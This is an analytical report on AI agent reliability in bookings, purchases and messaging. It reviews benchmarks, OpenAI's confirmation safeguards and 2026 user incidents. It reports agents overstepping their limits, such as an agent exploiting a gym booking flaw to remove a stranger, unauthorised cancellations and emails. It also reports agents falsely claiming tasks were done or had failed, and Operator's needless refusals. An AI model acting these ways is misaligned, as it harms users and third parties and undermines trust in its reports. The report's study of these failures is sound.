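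*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 467 tasks that involved calling business software, with five tries at each task. Compared with their scores on a single try, the strongest models scored only 1.8 to 3.8 points lower when all five tries had to succeed, while GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, scored 26 points lower. All 19 models were within seven points of each other when one success in five tries was enough, but they were spread over 44 points when all five had to succeed.

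Even the best models still don't reliably repeat their successes on harder tasks. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), where agents build parts of video games, the success rate is about 31 points lower when agents must get a task right in all five tries rather than in at least one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the top model in that test. Average scores can also hide a rare complete failure. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-5 ran a single task with several kinds of fault ten times. Six runs were perfect, three scored 0.81 and one scored zero.

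The best-known measure of AI progress uses a much lower success rate than bookings require. METR, an independent evaluator, reports a "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. In November 2026, it put the best public models at up to 27 hours on its newer tasks, also at 50% success. Horizons are much shorter at higher success rates. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14 and a half hours for 50% success and about one hour for 80%. It gives no figure for 99% because that would take many more tasks, and very short ones, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at similar rates too.

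### Fewer errors per booking, more bookings

If that expectation is right, agents will keep getting better at avoiding errors as well as at hard tasks, and today's booking errors may mostly be temporary. Small improvements at each stage also compound over a long task. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed one stage of a task 88% of the time, and the weaker GLM-5.3-Flash 74%. Over six stages, the rates fell to 47% and 16%.

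Long tasks may fail less often than multiplying single-step success rates suggests. In Wan and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 succeeded on about 95% of single steps, which would imply a 35% success rate on 20-step chains if errors were independent. It completed 73%. Part of the difference arises because the grading doesn't recheck every step, but the researchers also think that a model that handles the early steps of a task well tends to handle the later ones well too.

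Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that never failed would also be perfectly reliable, but they say that no model is near that point on realistic tasks and that researchers keep moving on to harder ones. In *New Paper*, a post about the study, they tentatively suggest that unreliability helps explain why agents have changed the economy only gradually despite high test scores.

Wider use can increase the total number of errors even as models improve, which is another reason not to wait for better models. Suppose agents make a million bookings a month and get 5% wrong, which is 50,000 errors. If the error rate falls to 0.5% while use grows to 20 million bookings a month, there are 100,000 errors. Each booking is ten times less likely to go wrong, so the higher total gives no individual traveller a reason to avoid agents. But hotels, banks and customer-service desks have twice as many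 mistakes to correct, and the people affected had less reason to expect one.

Better models will probably remove many errors of skill, such as picking the wrong lamp or misreading a baggage rule. Other errors come from missing information, such as which of two similarly named friends a user meant, or whether a hotel received a booking when its reply was lost. A better model avoids these only if it asks or checks before it acts, and the tests of incomplete instructions suggest that agents in 2026 still often guessed. How much this matters depends on whether anyone reviews the result first. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent which succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but is unacceptable if it acts alone.

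## 2025: Agents that ask before they buy or send

An agent that sometimes makes mistakes is safer when a person can stop them before they take effect. OpenAI built such a check into Operator, an agent it released to a limited group of users in January 2025. Operator used websites by reading screenshots of them. It could order groceries, book a restaurant or buy event tickets, but it had to ask the user for confirmation before paying or sending anything.

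OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a report on the agent's safety tests, explains how the company decided which actions needed approval. OpenAI separated tasks, such as buying a pair of shoes, from the actions they involve, such as searching, checking out and paying. It then rated both by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse the result. Searching for shoes is harmless, but paying for the wrong pair would annoy the user, so Operator had to ask before paying. OpenAI considered some tasks too risky even with approval.

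| Safeguard | Where it applied | What the agent did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confirmation request | Purchases, emails, deletions | Prepared the action, then asked before the final step |
| Refusal | Stock trades, banking transactions, high-stakes decisions | Declined the task |
| Watch mode | Sensitive websites, such as email | Paused when the user became inactive or left the page |

*ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) quotes Operator's standing instructions from a copy obtained by Johann Rehberger. They required the model to ask the user before the last step of any task with outside effects, including edits to data and appointments, but not before intermediate steps such as adding an item to a cart. Someone buying ten groceries would therefore be asked once, before the order was placed, and not before each item was added.

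In a test using artificial examples, Operator refused 94% of the high-risk tasks it was meant to refuse. It was also overcautious on a standard set of chatbot prompts, where it avoided needless refusals only 55% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o, the model it was based on.

### Thirteen errors in 100 everyday tasks

OpenAI also ran the model without these safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled the tasks it expected from users, such as shopping and managing email. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible, or possibly severe:

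- It sent an email to the wrong recipient.
- It wrongly removed labels from many emails at once.
- It did the same in a second task.
- It set a reminder to take medication for the wrong date.
- It ordered the wrong item from a food delivery service.

The medication reminder shows why OpenAI rated severity separately from ease of reversal. Correcting a reminder takes seconds, but the user may not discover the mistake until after missing a dose. The wrong food order cost more money but probably did less harm.

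None of the five serious errors was a duplicate booking, but 100 tasks are too few to show that duplicates are very rare. An error that affects one task in 100 has a 37% chance of not appearing in a run of that size. Five serious errors in 100 tasks are also compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 11%. The prompts were OpenAI's guess at what people would ask for, so the rate in actual use could differ.

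### How often the agents ask

In tests on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, Operator asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases that required it, a measure called confirmation recall. It went ahead without asking in roughly one case in 12. OpenAI also states that confirmation requests reduced the risk from the model's mistakes by approximately 90%, but does not explain how it calculated this.

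In May 2025, OpenAI moved Operator to a newer model, o3. The company repeated the test and reported 94% recall, with the model asking for confirmation before every financial transaction in the set (OpenAI, 2025). Needless refusals on agent tasks fell from 30% to 13%.

ChatGPT agent followed in July, combining Operator's browser with a research tool and access to apps such as Google Drive. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives the agent's recall as 91.0%. The company calls this an underestimate because many of the failures it counted were not real failures. The same table lists the two versions of Operator at 90.8% and 92.1%, lower than the 92% and 94% first published, so a difference of a point or two between agents means little. Recall was much higher for critical actions, at 99.9% for high-stakes messages and 100% for payments and for changes to who can open a document.

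| Agent or model | Date | General recall | Payments | High-stakes messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator (GPT-4o) | January 2025 | 92% | not given | not given |
| Operator (o3) | May 2025 | 94% | 100% | not given |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 91.0% | 100% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 94% | 100% | 98% |

The 2026 rows come from a revised test, so they can't show whether agents have improved since 2025. The two models scored about the same on the new test, except that OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports 98% recall for high-stakes messages, down from 100%. At 98%, the agent sends one in 50 of these messages without asking first.

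OpenAI trained a single confirmation policy into its earlier models. *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to follow the confirmation policy in its written instructions, alongside OpenAI's own rules for high-risk actions. OpenAI can now correct a rule without retraining the model, and outside developers can write their own policies. Two travel apps built on the same model may ask users for confirmation at different points, so OpenAI's recall figures don't exactly describe either app.

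An agent that asked before every click would score 100% on recall, so high recall alone doesn't make an agent good. OpenAI checks separately for needless confirmation requests, in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and groups them with deceptive behaviours.

### The serious errors that remain

A confirmation request prevents an error only if the agent asks and the user notices the problem. The number of errors left over is therefore:

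remaining serious errors = base rate × (1 − recall × share the user catches)

The base rate is the number of serious errors the agent would make without asking, which was 5 per 100 tasks in OpenAI's test. With 92% recall and a user who catches every error the agent asks about, 0.4 errors per 100 tasks remain (5 × (1 − 0.92 × 1)). If the user catches only half of them, 2.7 remain (5 × (1 − 0.92 × 0.5)).

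| Share of errors the user catches | Errors left per 100 tasks, 92% recall | Errors left per 100 tasks, 100% recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.4 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Half | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| None | 5 | 5 |

If a user catches half the errors, an agent that asked every time it should would prevent only another 0.2 errors per 100 tasks. Getting that user to catch three quarters of the errors would prevent about 1.1. In OpenAI's tests, agents already ask before nearly all payments, so the remaining payment errors depend almost entirely on how often the agent is wrong and how carefully people read the request, which researchers have since tested.

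OpenAI's 90% reduction in risk would leave 0.5 errors per 100 tasks. By this formula, users would have to catch 98% of the errors they are shown. The company may have calculated the figure differently, but it looks like a best case in which the user reads every request and knows what to look for.

The formula assumes that the policy covers every action where an error occurs. Suppose it misses one of the five, perhaps because the agent treats a medication reminder as a private note rather than an appointment. Nobody gets the chance to stop that error, so the number of errors left rises from 0.4 to 1.3 with a perfect user, and from 2.7 to 3.2 with one who catches half.

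It also assumes that the agent asks as reliably when it is making a mistake as when it isn't, which may be too optimistic. An agent that misreads a page and doesn't realise that a button sends the email will send it by mistake without asking. Finally, the 5 per 100 comes from a small test of a model that is almost two years old. If the true rate is between 2 and 11 per 100, a user who catches half the errors would be left with about one to six per 100.

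### Dots and unauthorised purchases

OpenAI launched Dots, its always-running agents, in September 2026 on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the agent did something its user hadn't authorised, which is closer to what a user cares about than recall. OpenAI tested the models in realistic workplace software, including email and messaging. It deliberately made the tests hard, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, though every task could be done safely. It ran each model with and without the written policy on when to ask.

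| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| All types | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy of asking first reduced unauthorised transactions by about 80% for the older Sol but only 37% for Astra. Astra made fewer mistakes without the policy than Sol did with it, so, at least in these tests, using the better model helped the user more than adding the policy.

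Earlier tests found 100% recall for payments. The newer tasks probably produced the 4.3% for transactions because they make it hard to tell what the user has authorised. An agent can reliably ask for approval when a task clearly requires it and still go wrong when it misjudges what the user has already approved. OpenAI chose difficult cases, so the figure doesn't mean that one purchase in 23 by a Dot is unauthorised.

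OpenAI wrote a separate confirmation policy for Dots, which often act without a new request from the user. In an even harder selection of these tests, severe violations occurred at a rate of 0.84%. Another safeguard, called auto-review, uses a second model that can review a proposed action and block it. Auto-review performed slightly worse when the agent had misjudged whether the user had given permission.

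Dots were more likely to overstep in longer assignments. OpenAI gave them an initial task, several related ones and a final task, and often changed what they were allowed to do along the way without telling them directly. Moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, occurred in 8.6% of runs with seven tasks and 19.7% of runs with 12. A longer run gives an agent more chances to overstep, but the rate rose faster than the number of tasks. None of the violations was severe. In another test, where the user explicitly changed a permission, Dots adapted correctly in all 17 cases.

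According to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, an OpenAI safety executive said in September that the company would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell slightly short on "staying within scope and authorization".

### Approval enforced by software

Recall falls short of 100% because a language model decides whether to ask. A payment system can instead require approval for every purchase, whatever the model decides. OpenAI introduced such a system, ChatGPT Wallet, in November 2026 for some US users of Dots. Users must approve each purchase with a face or fingerprint scan, much as with Meta's Muse, according to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026). Financial Express' *What is ChatGPT Wallet, and how to set it up* reports that users can review the items and the total first, and that the agent never receives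 the card number.

The scan protects only purchases that go through the wallet. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* points out that Dots can also make purchases with cards saved on shops' own websites. Those purchases still need the user's approval, but the wallet can't enforce that requirement.

Another way to avoid relying on the model's judgement is to give it read-only tools. When Dots do background research on their own initiative, they can't send messages, change anything in an app or control the browser, according to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*. A Dot can notice an unpaid invoice this way and draft a reminder, but it needs the user's approval to send it.

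### Errors that survive approval

An agent bases its confirmation request on its own reading of the task, so an earlier misreading may appear in the request as fact. In the Naples mix-up, a request to approve "two nights in Naples" would look right even though the hotel was in Florida. Operator's rule of asking only at the last step made this more likely, because the user had no say when the agent chose the city.

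Some confirmation requests leave out the detail that would reveal a mistake. In one OpenAI example, a user wants to delete every email with a certain label. Operator reports that it has selected them all and asks whether to proceed. It doesn't mention how many there are or whether any look important, though the user can check the agent's screen. In another example, Operator names the recipient of an email and describes its purpose, but the user can see the wording only on the screen.

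Tom's Guide recommends telling a Dot to include the full cost of a purchase, with shipping, taxes and any recurring charges, and the exact text and recipients of a message. For a hotel, the town and country, the dates and the cancellation terms would be just as useful. These details help only if the agent takes them from the hotel's latest data. If it writes them from memory, it may repeat the same mistake and make it more convincing.

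Approval doesn't prevent duplicates either. If the hotel's reply gets lost after an approved booking, the agent may try again, reasoning that the user has already agreed. If it asks again, the second request will look just like the first, and the user may assume that the first attempt failed. To prevent the duplicate, the agent needs a read-back or an idempotency key.

Approval can't prevent an agent from falsely reporting that it completed a task. The user approves a booking before the agent makes it, so the approval isn't evidence that the hotel received it.

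### The cost of asking

Frequent requests for permission or help make an agent much less convenient. Futurism's *OpenAI's New AI Agent Takes One Hour to Order Food* objected in July 2025 that users of ChatGPT agent couldn't start an important task and walk away, because the agent would need their permission partway through. Isa Fulford, who led the research, had used it to order cupcakes. The order took almost an hour, but she still found this easier than doing it herself. Users of Operator had complained that it was slow and that it asked for help with things it should have managed alone.

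Watch mode was even more demanding because the user had to stay on the page. That was tolerable for a single email in 2025, but it makes little sense for an always-running agent meant to work while its user does something else.

Dots drew the same complaint about constant requests. Alexander Embiricos, who leads OpenAI's product team for businesses, acknowledged that the initial settings were very conservative and said the company would adjust them, according to Chaco Prensa's *OpenAI busca ampliar su nuevo asistente dots* (2026). He also said users needed much finer controls, though they can already write their own rules about which actions require approval. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists broader settings for connected apps, including one that makes ChatGPT ask even before reading and another that lets it read without asking.

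OpenAI also plans to let people set spending limits in ChatGPT Wallet and approve certain purchases in advance, Financial Express reports. This would be a standing permission, like the one users could give the office assistant Friday. The agent no longer asks before making purchases covered by such a permission, so recall in the formula is zero and every error goes through. That may be acceptable for a weekly coffee order, where a mistake costs a few dollars and the shop accepts returns. It is much riskier for non-refundable flights, even when the fare is within the spending limit.

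## 2026: Booking and messaging errors reported by users

During 2026, users of Meta's agent, Muse, and four other assistants described bookings, cancellations and messages that went wrong. Some of the agents acted without asking, and in one case the user had given a permission that covered more than he realised. When Meta launched Muse in September 2026, it promised much the same check that OpenAI had built into Operator. Muse would ask for approval before sending an email or completing a purchase, and would handle "low-risk" tasks alone, according to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop*. Meta expected its safety systems to make mistakes rarer and less harmful.

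None of these accounts includes a full log of the agent's tool calls. The explanations come from users, companies, journalists and the agents. An agent's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence because a language model can write a plausible explanation without any record of why it acted.

### A hotel stay booked twice

The Information's *Meta's Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414* describes how a reporter had Muse book two nights at a Marriott hotel in Santa Monica, California, within days of the agent's launch. These details come from Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026), a French summary that AI agents wrote and the site published without human review, so some may be wrong.

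According to the summary, the reporter provided his card details through a process involving the bank Chase and the payment company Stripe. Muse then displayed an error message stating that the payment had failed and the card had not been charged, but the charge had gone through. When the reporter showed Muse a screenshot of the charge, it produced a Marriott confirmation number, but it had made two reservations for the same stay. Hotel staff cancelled one, which saved the reporter a further $408 plus taxes and fees.

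Muse had therefore made two errors, a duplicate booking and a false report of failure. The card charge exposed the false report because it was recorded independently of Muse. The confirmation number showed that one reservation existed but couldn't rule out a second. To find a duplicate, someone has to look up every reservation in the guest's name for those dates.

The cause remains unknown. Muse may have tried again after the payment seemed to fail, or it may have made the second reservation only when the reporter challenged it. A fault in the payment or hotel system could also have contributed. A log showing the time of each call would probably identify the cause. A safeguard against repeated requests would help if Muse had retried the booking, but might not if it had started a new one to have a confirmation number to show.

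### Dinners, a swimsuit and a cancelled flight

Several reports concern Instinct, a startup's agent that people instruct by text message, WhatsApp or phone call. It can phone restaurants that don't take online bookings. Instinct opened to more users by invitation in August and had more than 100,000 users by mid-September, according to Al Bayan's *«إنستينكت».. مساعد شخصي ذكي أم حصان طروادة؟* (2026).

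Annica Benning, who works in communications in San Francisco, had used Instinct for about a month when she described two errors to Katherine Bindley of the Wall Street Journal, whose article also appeared in Mint. The first was an unwanted dinner reservation. Benning was visiting New York and had Instinct handling her restaurant bookings, so the agent had some reason to book a table, but she says it knew she had other plans that evening. It told her about the booking after making it. The restaurant charged $50 a head for no-shows, so she had the agent cancel the table and ask for the fee to be waived. The restaurant agreed.

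Benning also reported an unwanted swimsuit order. She had returned a swimsuit to an online shop and asked Instinct to suggest alternatives from the same site. The agent picked a bikini and sent her a link to approve it. She says she never did, but she received a confirmation email anyway. She couldn't cancel the order, and when she spoke to Bindley she was waiting for the parcel and hoping the shop would take it back.

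Benning's explanation is that Instinct sends an approval link for credit card purchases, and this one used store credit. If she is right, the safeguard depended on the payment method. ChatGPT Wallet has a similar gap, since its fingerprint or face scan protects only purchases that go through the wallet. An agent can also pay with store credit, loyalty points, gift cards or cards saved on a shop's own site, all without handling a card number. To cover every purchase, a rule has to apply when the agent places the order, regardless of the payment method.

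Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) collected two more complaints about Instinct from posts on X. In one, a man in Los Angeles had to pay $200 after the agent booked a restaurant without his authorisation. The charge is a cancellation fee in the article's text but a no-show fee in its headline. A no-show fee would suggest that he learned of the booking too late to cancel, whereas Benning found out in time and paid nothing.

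In the other, a user asked Instinct to look up the cancellation terms for a flight, and the agent cancelled the flight, reportedly before showing the fee. Adrasis's booking interface separates looking up the fee from cancelling, but a website may not. A traveller may have to press a button marked "cancel" to see the fee, then make a final decision on the next page. An agent looking for the fee on such a site could confirm the cancellation by mistake. This explanation is a guess, and neither the post's author nor the company has supplied a record that would confirm it. It is also unclear whether the user got the seat back.

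Investor Katie Jacobs Stanton said in August that the AI agent Instinct had sent an email on her behalf before showing it to her, Al Bayan reports, citing TechCrunch. The email was unremarkable, but she had expected to see it first. She disconnected her email from the agent, which prevented further messages but did not retract the one already sent.

Disconnecting an agent may not end its use of old mail either. Another user, Claire Vo, disconnected Instinct from her Google account at 11 a.m. and received a summary of her email at 2 p.m. The agent told her it had kept earlier messages so it could search them. According to Instinct's privacy policy of 17 November, the company stops keeping and using data obtained directly from Google Workspace once a user disconnects it, unless the law requires otherwise.

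### A stranger removed from a gym's waiting list

Andrew, an Australian who works in the AI industry, asked his agent to get him into a morning class at his gym. He was using OpenClaw, open-source software that people run themselves with a model they choose, in this case Anthropic's Claude. The agent reported that it had booked the class for months ahead, which the gym doesn't allow. It had also removed the person at the top of the waiting list, which moved Andrew from fourth place to third, according to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (2026). When he told it to put the person back, it said it couldn't.

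The agent described the removal as a test that had gone through. It removed the person through a security flaw in the booking software, but the flaw doesn't explain why it tried. Neither Anthropic nor the software's developer answered requests for comment. Andrew took the episode as a warning to use the agent responsibly, though Engadget's writer wondered what he could have done differently. Users who ask for a place in a class don't normally tell the agent not to remove anyone else.

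Unlike Muse in the hotel case, this agent described its actions accurately and promptly. That didn't help the person it had removed, who wasn't part of the conversation and wasn't asked to confirm. A stronger model may be more likely to cause this kind of harm, because a weaker one probably wouldn't have found the flaw. To avoid such harm, an agent has to identify which available actions are off limits. Here, the software permitted a cancellation that only the other member or the gym had the right to make.

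### A keyboard buyer at the door

In late September, Matt Robb, a Toronto video maker who reviews consumer technology, put Meta's AI agent, Muse, in charge of his Facebook Marketplace sales as an experiment. He was selling a Logitech keyboard for 15 Canadian dollars. Within a day, and without his knowledge, Muse had accepted an offer, given the buyer Robb's home address and arranged an evening pickup, according to the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026).

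NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* reconstructs the evening from Robb's screenshots. The buyer said he would come between eight and ten. He reached the building at about 9:15 and sent several messages. At 9:27 an automatic reply told him, "Yep I'm here!" No one came down. He left at 9:38, upset, and gave Robb a negative rating.

Muse then apologised to the buyer in Robb's name before telling Robb what had happened. It recommended changing the automatic replies so that they wouldn't state he was at home without checking. Robb told it never to agree to a pickup again without asking him, and it promised to comply.

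Robb at first said he had approved neither the address nor the deal. David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs replied that the company was investigating and that, in similar reports, it had consistently found that Muse followed direct instructions and asked for permission correctly. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, pointed out that neither this reply nor Robb's screenshots established whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used them exactly as he had given them.

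After going through the records with Meta, Robb added that Muse had asked during setup whether it could message Marketplace buyers once or always, and he had chosen "Allow Always". SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu* (2026) reports that the permission covered replies based on a template that included the pickup address he had entered. He had still expected Muse to check with him before accepting an offer. Meta found no breach of his privacy settings. Robb said the company promised to explain more clearly what the permission allows.

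Both sides had a point. Robb had given Muse standing permission to send messages, but that one permission covered messages with different consequences. In a sale, a message can accept a price, reveal where the seller lives or promise that he is at home. A spending limit wouldn't have caught the problem, because the item was cheap and Robb was receiving money. Separate permissions for answering questions, accepting offers and sharing an address would have matched his expectations better, but he would have had to answer more questions during setup.

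The automatic reply was wrong regardless of what Robb had allowed. Muse had no apparent basis for telling the buyer that he was there, and the buyer couldn't tell that software had written the message. Robb suggested labelling such replies "Sent By Muse".

Robb and the buyer later cleared up the misunderstanding, and the buyer came back and bought something else. But he still knew Robb's address. Robb told the Associated Press that the result could have been far worse if a stranger had turned up at the home of someone more vulnerable. He disconnected Muse from most of his apps but said he would consider using it again.

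Robb had set a minimum price for another item he was selling, but Muse apparently suggested to a buyer that he would take $100 less. The Los Angeles Times reports that Meta acknowledged the agent's mistake but didn't explain it. Permission to send messages can't account for this error, because Muse didn't follow Robb's explicit instruction.

### Bank balances, guests and 500 messages

Shane Mac, a startup chief executive in Nashville, tried to keep his private and working lives apart by using two agents. Both were Grok Bots, made by SpaceXAI. One, which he called "Personal CFO", could read his bank accounts but not move money. The other, "Chief of Staff", had access to his company's Slack. Bindley's story opens with Mac's case, in which a post in a company chat showed his bank balances, building costs for a house project, and his payments for Netflix and car insurance.

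Read-only access to Mac's bank kept the agent from moving his money, but it could still post what it read anywhere it was able to write. Mac thought it had mixed up the chat groups because it handled an ambiguous instruction badly. When he demanded an explanation, the agent replied that it had chosen the wrong audience, but didn't explain why. It is also unclear how the personal agent's data reached the work Slack, since Mac believed he had separated the two. The Grok Bot team told him it had fixed the problem, but staff had already seen the figures.

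Shalini Dinesh, who lives in Austin, used Muse to organise her son's 13th birthday party at a paintball venue. Muse texted each parent a release form and clothing advice, found restaurants that could deliver food suitable for the guests' allergies, and chose party bags. It then treated two invited children with the same first name as one person, so only one appeared on the list of those coming. Dinesh checked the list and corrected it.

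Dinesh said Muse had searched the replies for exact keywords and didn't count a friendly "see you there" as acceptance. That might explain a missing guest, but the merged names look like a separate fault. Muse apparently identified children by first name alone, although it had been writing to two different sets of parents. The mistake affected only a list, which Dinesh could fix in moments. It would have been harder to correct if Muse had used the list to tell a family that their child had no place, or to order food without regard to one child's allergy.

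The largest number of unwanted messages came from OpenClaw. Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, began using it at the end of January 2026, at first to email himself a daily news digest. After he gave it access to iMessage, Apple's messaging service, it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife, and others to apparently random contacts, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026).

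Boyd blamed the software, which he considered crude and rushed. He may be right, but this doesn't identify the fault. The case involved at least two kinds of error, since some people got far too many messages and others should have got none. A successful trial can reveal little about such errors, because an agent that sends one email a day to its owner has no chance to pick the wrong person, and any repetition bothers only him. A cap on messages per hour would have limited the damage even without a known cause.

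### A return flight that Delta's assistant said it had kept

Colleen McCarthy, a Delta Air Lines frequent flyer with high status, had used miles to book a return trip from New York to Los Angeles. She wanted to cancel the flight out and keep the flight home. Delta Concierge, the assistant in the airline's app, told her it had done this, but the whole ticket had been cancelled, according to the blog View from the Wing (2026). Concierge is the airline's assistant rather than a personal agent like Muse or Instinct, but the error is the same as when a personal agent falsely reports that it has completed a task.

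This case has better evidence than most. McCarthy posted Delta's refund record, which lists both flights and shows that all 32,400 miles and the $11.20 in taxes were refunded. The record contradicts the chat, so the main fact doesn't depend on her memory. How clearly she phrased her request hardly matters, because Concierge told her explicitly that the flight home was still booked.

The blogger suspects that the trouble began with the ticket's structure. A return trip looks like two flights to a passenger but can be a single ticket with two parts. To remove one part, the airline may have to reissue the ticket, possibly at a new price. Concierge may have requested a full cancellation, or Delta's older systems may have treated its request as one. The language model then described what McCarthy had wanted without checking what had happened. This explanation fits the facts well, but the blogger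 is inferring it from outside, and Delta hasn't confirmed it.

Readers of the blog argued about whether cancelling the first flight should affect the second. Even if Delta's rules required a new price, Concierge should have quoted it and let McCarthy decide before it cancelled anything. Retrieving the reservation afterwards would have revealed the problem while she was still in the chat.

McCarthy said Delta's reservations staff told her they couldn't restore the trip and that a one-way ticket home would cost almost twice as much. She got a full refund but was still worse off, because the old price was no longer available.

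Human staff make similar mistakes. View from the Wing describes a Delta employee who voided a passenger's entire ticket while changing it, and a Virgin Atlantic employee who cancelled a reader's confirmed business-class seat without permission. Virgin eventually paid for a replacement. The author thinks AI could become better than the typical reservations agent, but warns that one faulty automated process can damage thousands of bookings in the same way. In June, Delta was planning to expand Concierge from 5% of app users to all of them in July.

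### The cases side by side

| What went wrong | Explanation, and who gave it | Who corrected it | What could not be undone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Muse booked a hotel twice and reported a failed payment | None established | Hotel staff | Nothing known |
| Instinct booked an unwanted dinner | None given | The user, through the agent | Nothing; the restaurant waived its fee |
| Instinct bought a swimsuit | Store credit needed no approval (user) | Nobody at the time of the report | The order itself, unless the shop accepted a return |
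| Instinct booked a restaurant without authority | None given | Not known | A $200 charge, as far as is known |
| Instinct cancelled a flight when asked for the terms | It cancelled before showing the cost (press report) | Not known | Not known |
| Instinct sent an email before showing it | None given | The user disconnected her mail | The sent email |
| An OpenClaw agent removed a stranger from a waiting list | A flaw in the gym's software made it possible (agent) | Nobody | The stranger's place, as far as the agent could tell |
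| Muse gave a buyer the seller's address | A standing permission covered a reply template (user, after a review with Meta) | The user, who set a new rule | The buyer knew the address |
| Muse offered a price below the minimum | Agent error (Meta) | Not known | Not known |
| Grok Bot posted bank details to a work chat | Ambiguous instruction and similar group names (user) | The developer said it fixed the fault | Colleagues had seen the details |
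| Muse merged two children on a guest list | It looked for exact keywords (user) | The user | Nothing |
| OpenClaw sent over 500 messages | Hastily made software (user) | Not known | The delivered messages |
| Delta Concierge cancelled a flight it said it had kept | It cancelled the full ticket and didn't check (blogger's guess) | Nobody; Delta's staff said they couldn't | The flight home at the old price |

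The agent told users about the problems with the dinner, the gym and the keyboard buyer, in the last case after the buyer had left. Other users learned of a problem from a card charge, a confirmation email or an employee. Someone who relied only on the agent's messages would have missed these problems, at least for a while.

### Limits of the evidence

The error rate can't be calculated from these cases because nobody has published how many bookings and messages went right. The agents are widely used, though. Globes' *בלי להוציא דולר על שיווק* reports that Muse had about 2.8 million installations in its first 12 days and that purchases through Instinct were approaching a rate of $1 billion a year, about half of it travel. Inc. Russia reports that nearly 40% of Instinct's users link a credit card within three weeks, and cites Meta's statement that more than a quarter of Muse users have bought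 something through the agent, with an average order above $200.

If Instinct's average purchase were also $200, a billion dollars would mean five million purchases a year. An error rate of one in 100 would produce 50,000 bad purchases a year, and a rate of one in 10,000 would produce 500. The press has described a handful, so the published cases don't show whether the agent is wrong often or very rarely. The number of purchases is probably lower, because travel usually costs more than $200, but this doesn't change the conclusion.

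Other companies see much less activity. In the last week of October, agents ordered four Uber rides and 500 Uber Eats deliveries, out of roughly 320 million rides and deliveries in total, according to Dellinger's *ChatGPT Is Ready to Reach Into Your Wallet*. DoorDash's chief executive put its total at perhaps several hundred orders, and Airbnb called its number of agent bookings immaterial. These companies may have missed some orders, since an agent that uses an ordinary web page can look like a person. But if Uber's count is right, an error rate as high as one in 20 would have produced only about 25 errors that week. A lack of complaints about food deliveries would then be little evidence that agents handle them well.

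The press is also more likely to report an error, such as a stranger arriving at night because of a CA$15 keyboard, than a correct restaurant booking. Still, journalists have published some favourable accounts. According to The Week's *Muse*, Eli Tan of The New York Times called Muse the most useful AI app he had ever used after it did dozens of everyday tasks for him, including ordering groceries and waiting on hold with his dental insurer. Tom's Guide's *I used Meta Muse to automate 10 tasks* was equally favourable, but most of its tasks were digests, price alerts and reminders, which offer few chances to book or send the wrong thing. Benning, the only one of these users to give a figure, said Instinct worked perfectly 90% of the time, though this was her impression rather than a count.

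The people who reported errors aren't typical users. They include a software engineer, a startup executive, an investor, a technology reporter and a gadget reviewer. They try new products early, connect many accounts and know how to reach an audience. Less experienced people might make more mistakes with permissions, or they might give an agent less to do. They may also fail to report errors they don't notice, such as a duplicate hotel charge on a card statement they never check.

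Users can be wrong about the cause of an error, as Robb's first account showed, so Singleton's statement that Muse had followed instructions in the cases behind earlier complaints deserves some weight. But Meta hasn't published those cases, and it later admitted the error over the minimum price. A company also has an interest in describing a confusing permission as the user's choice.

Retelling adds further errors. The headline on the hotel story gives $414, while the French summary gives $408 before taxes and fees. The OECD's international incident database lists the gym case as *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation*, in an entry whose text is AI-generated. Readers could take the title to mean that the agent cancelled Andrew's own booking. The entry also describes the agent as "misused", although Andrew had only asked for a place in a class. Anyone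 who counts incidents from such databases may count the same event twice or put it in the wrong category.

Direct Message News argues that Instinct's failures are typical of the product, but a few posts on X can't support that claim. A single case can still reveal a gap in a safeguard. If Benning's account is accurate, Instinct could spend store credit without approval, and the company had reason to close that gap however many customers it had affected.

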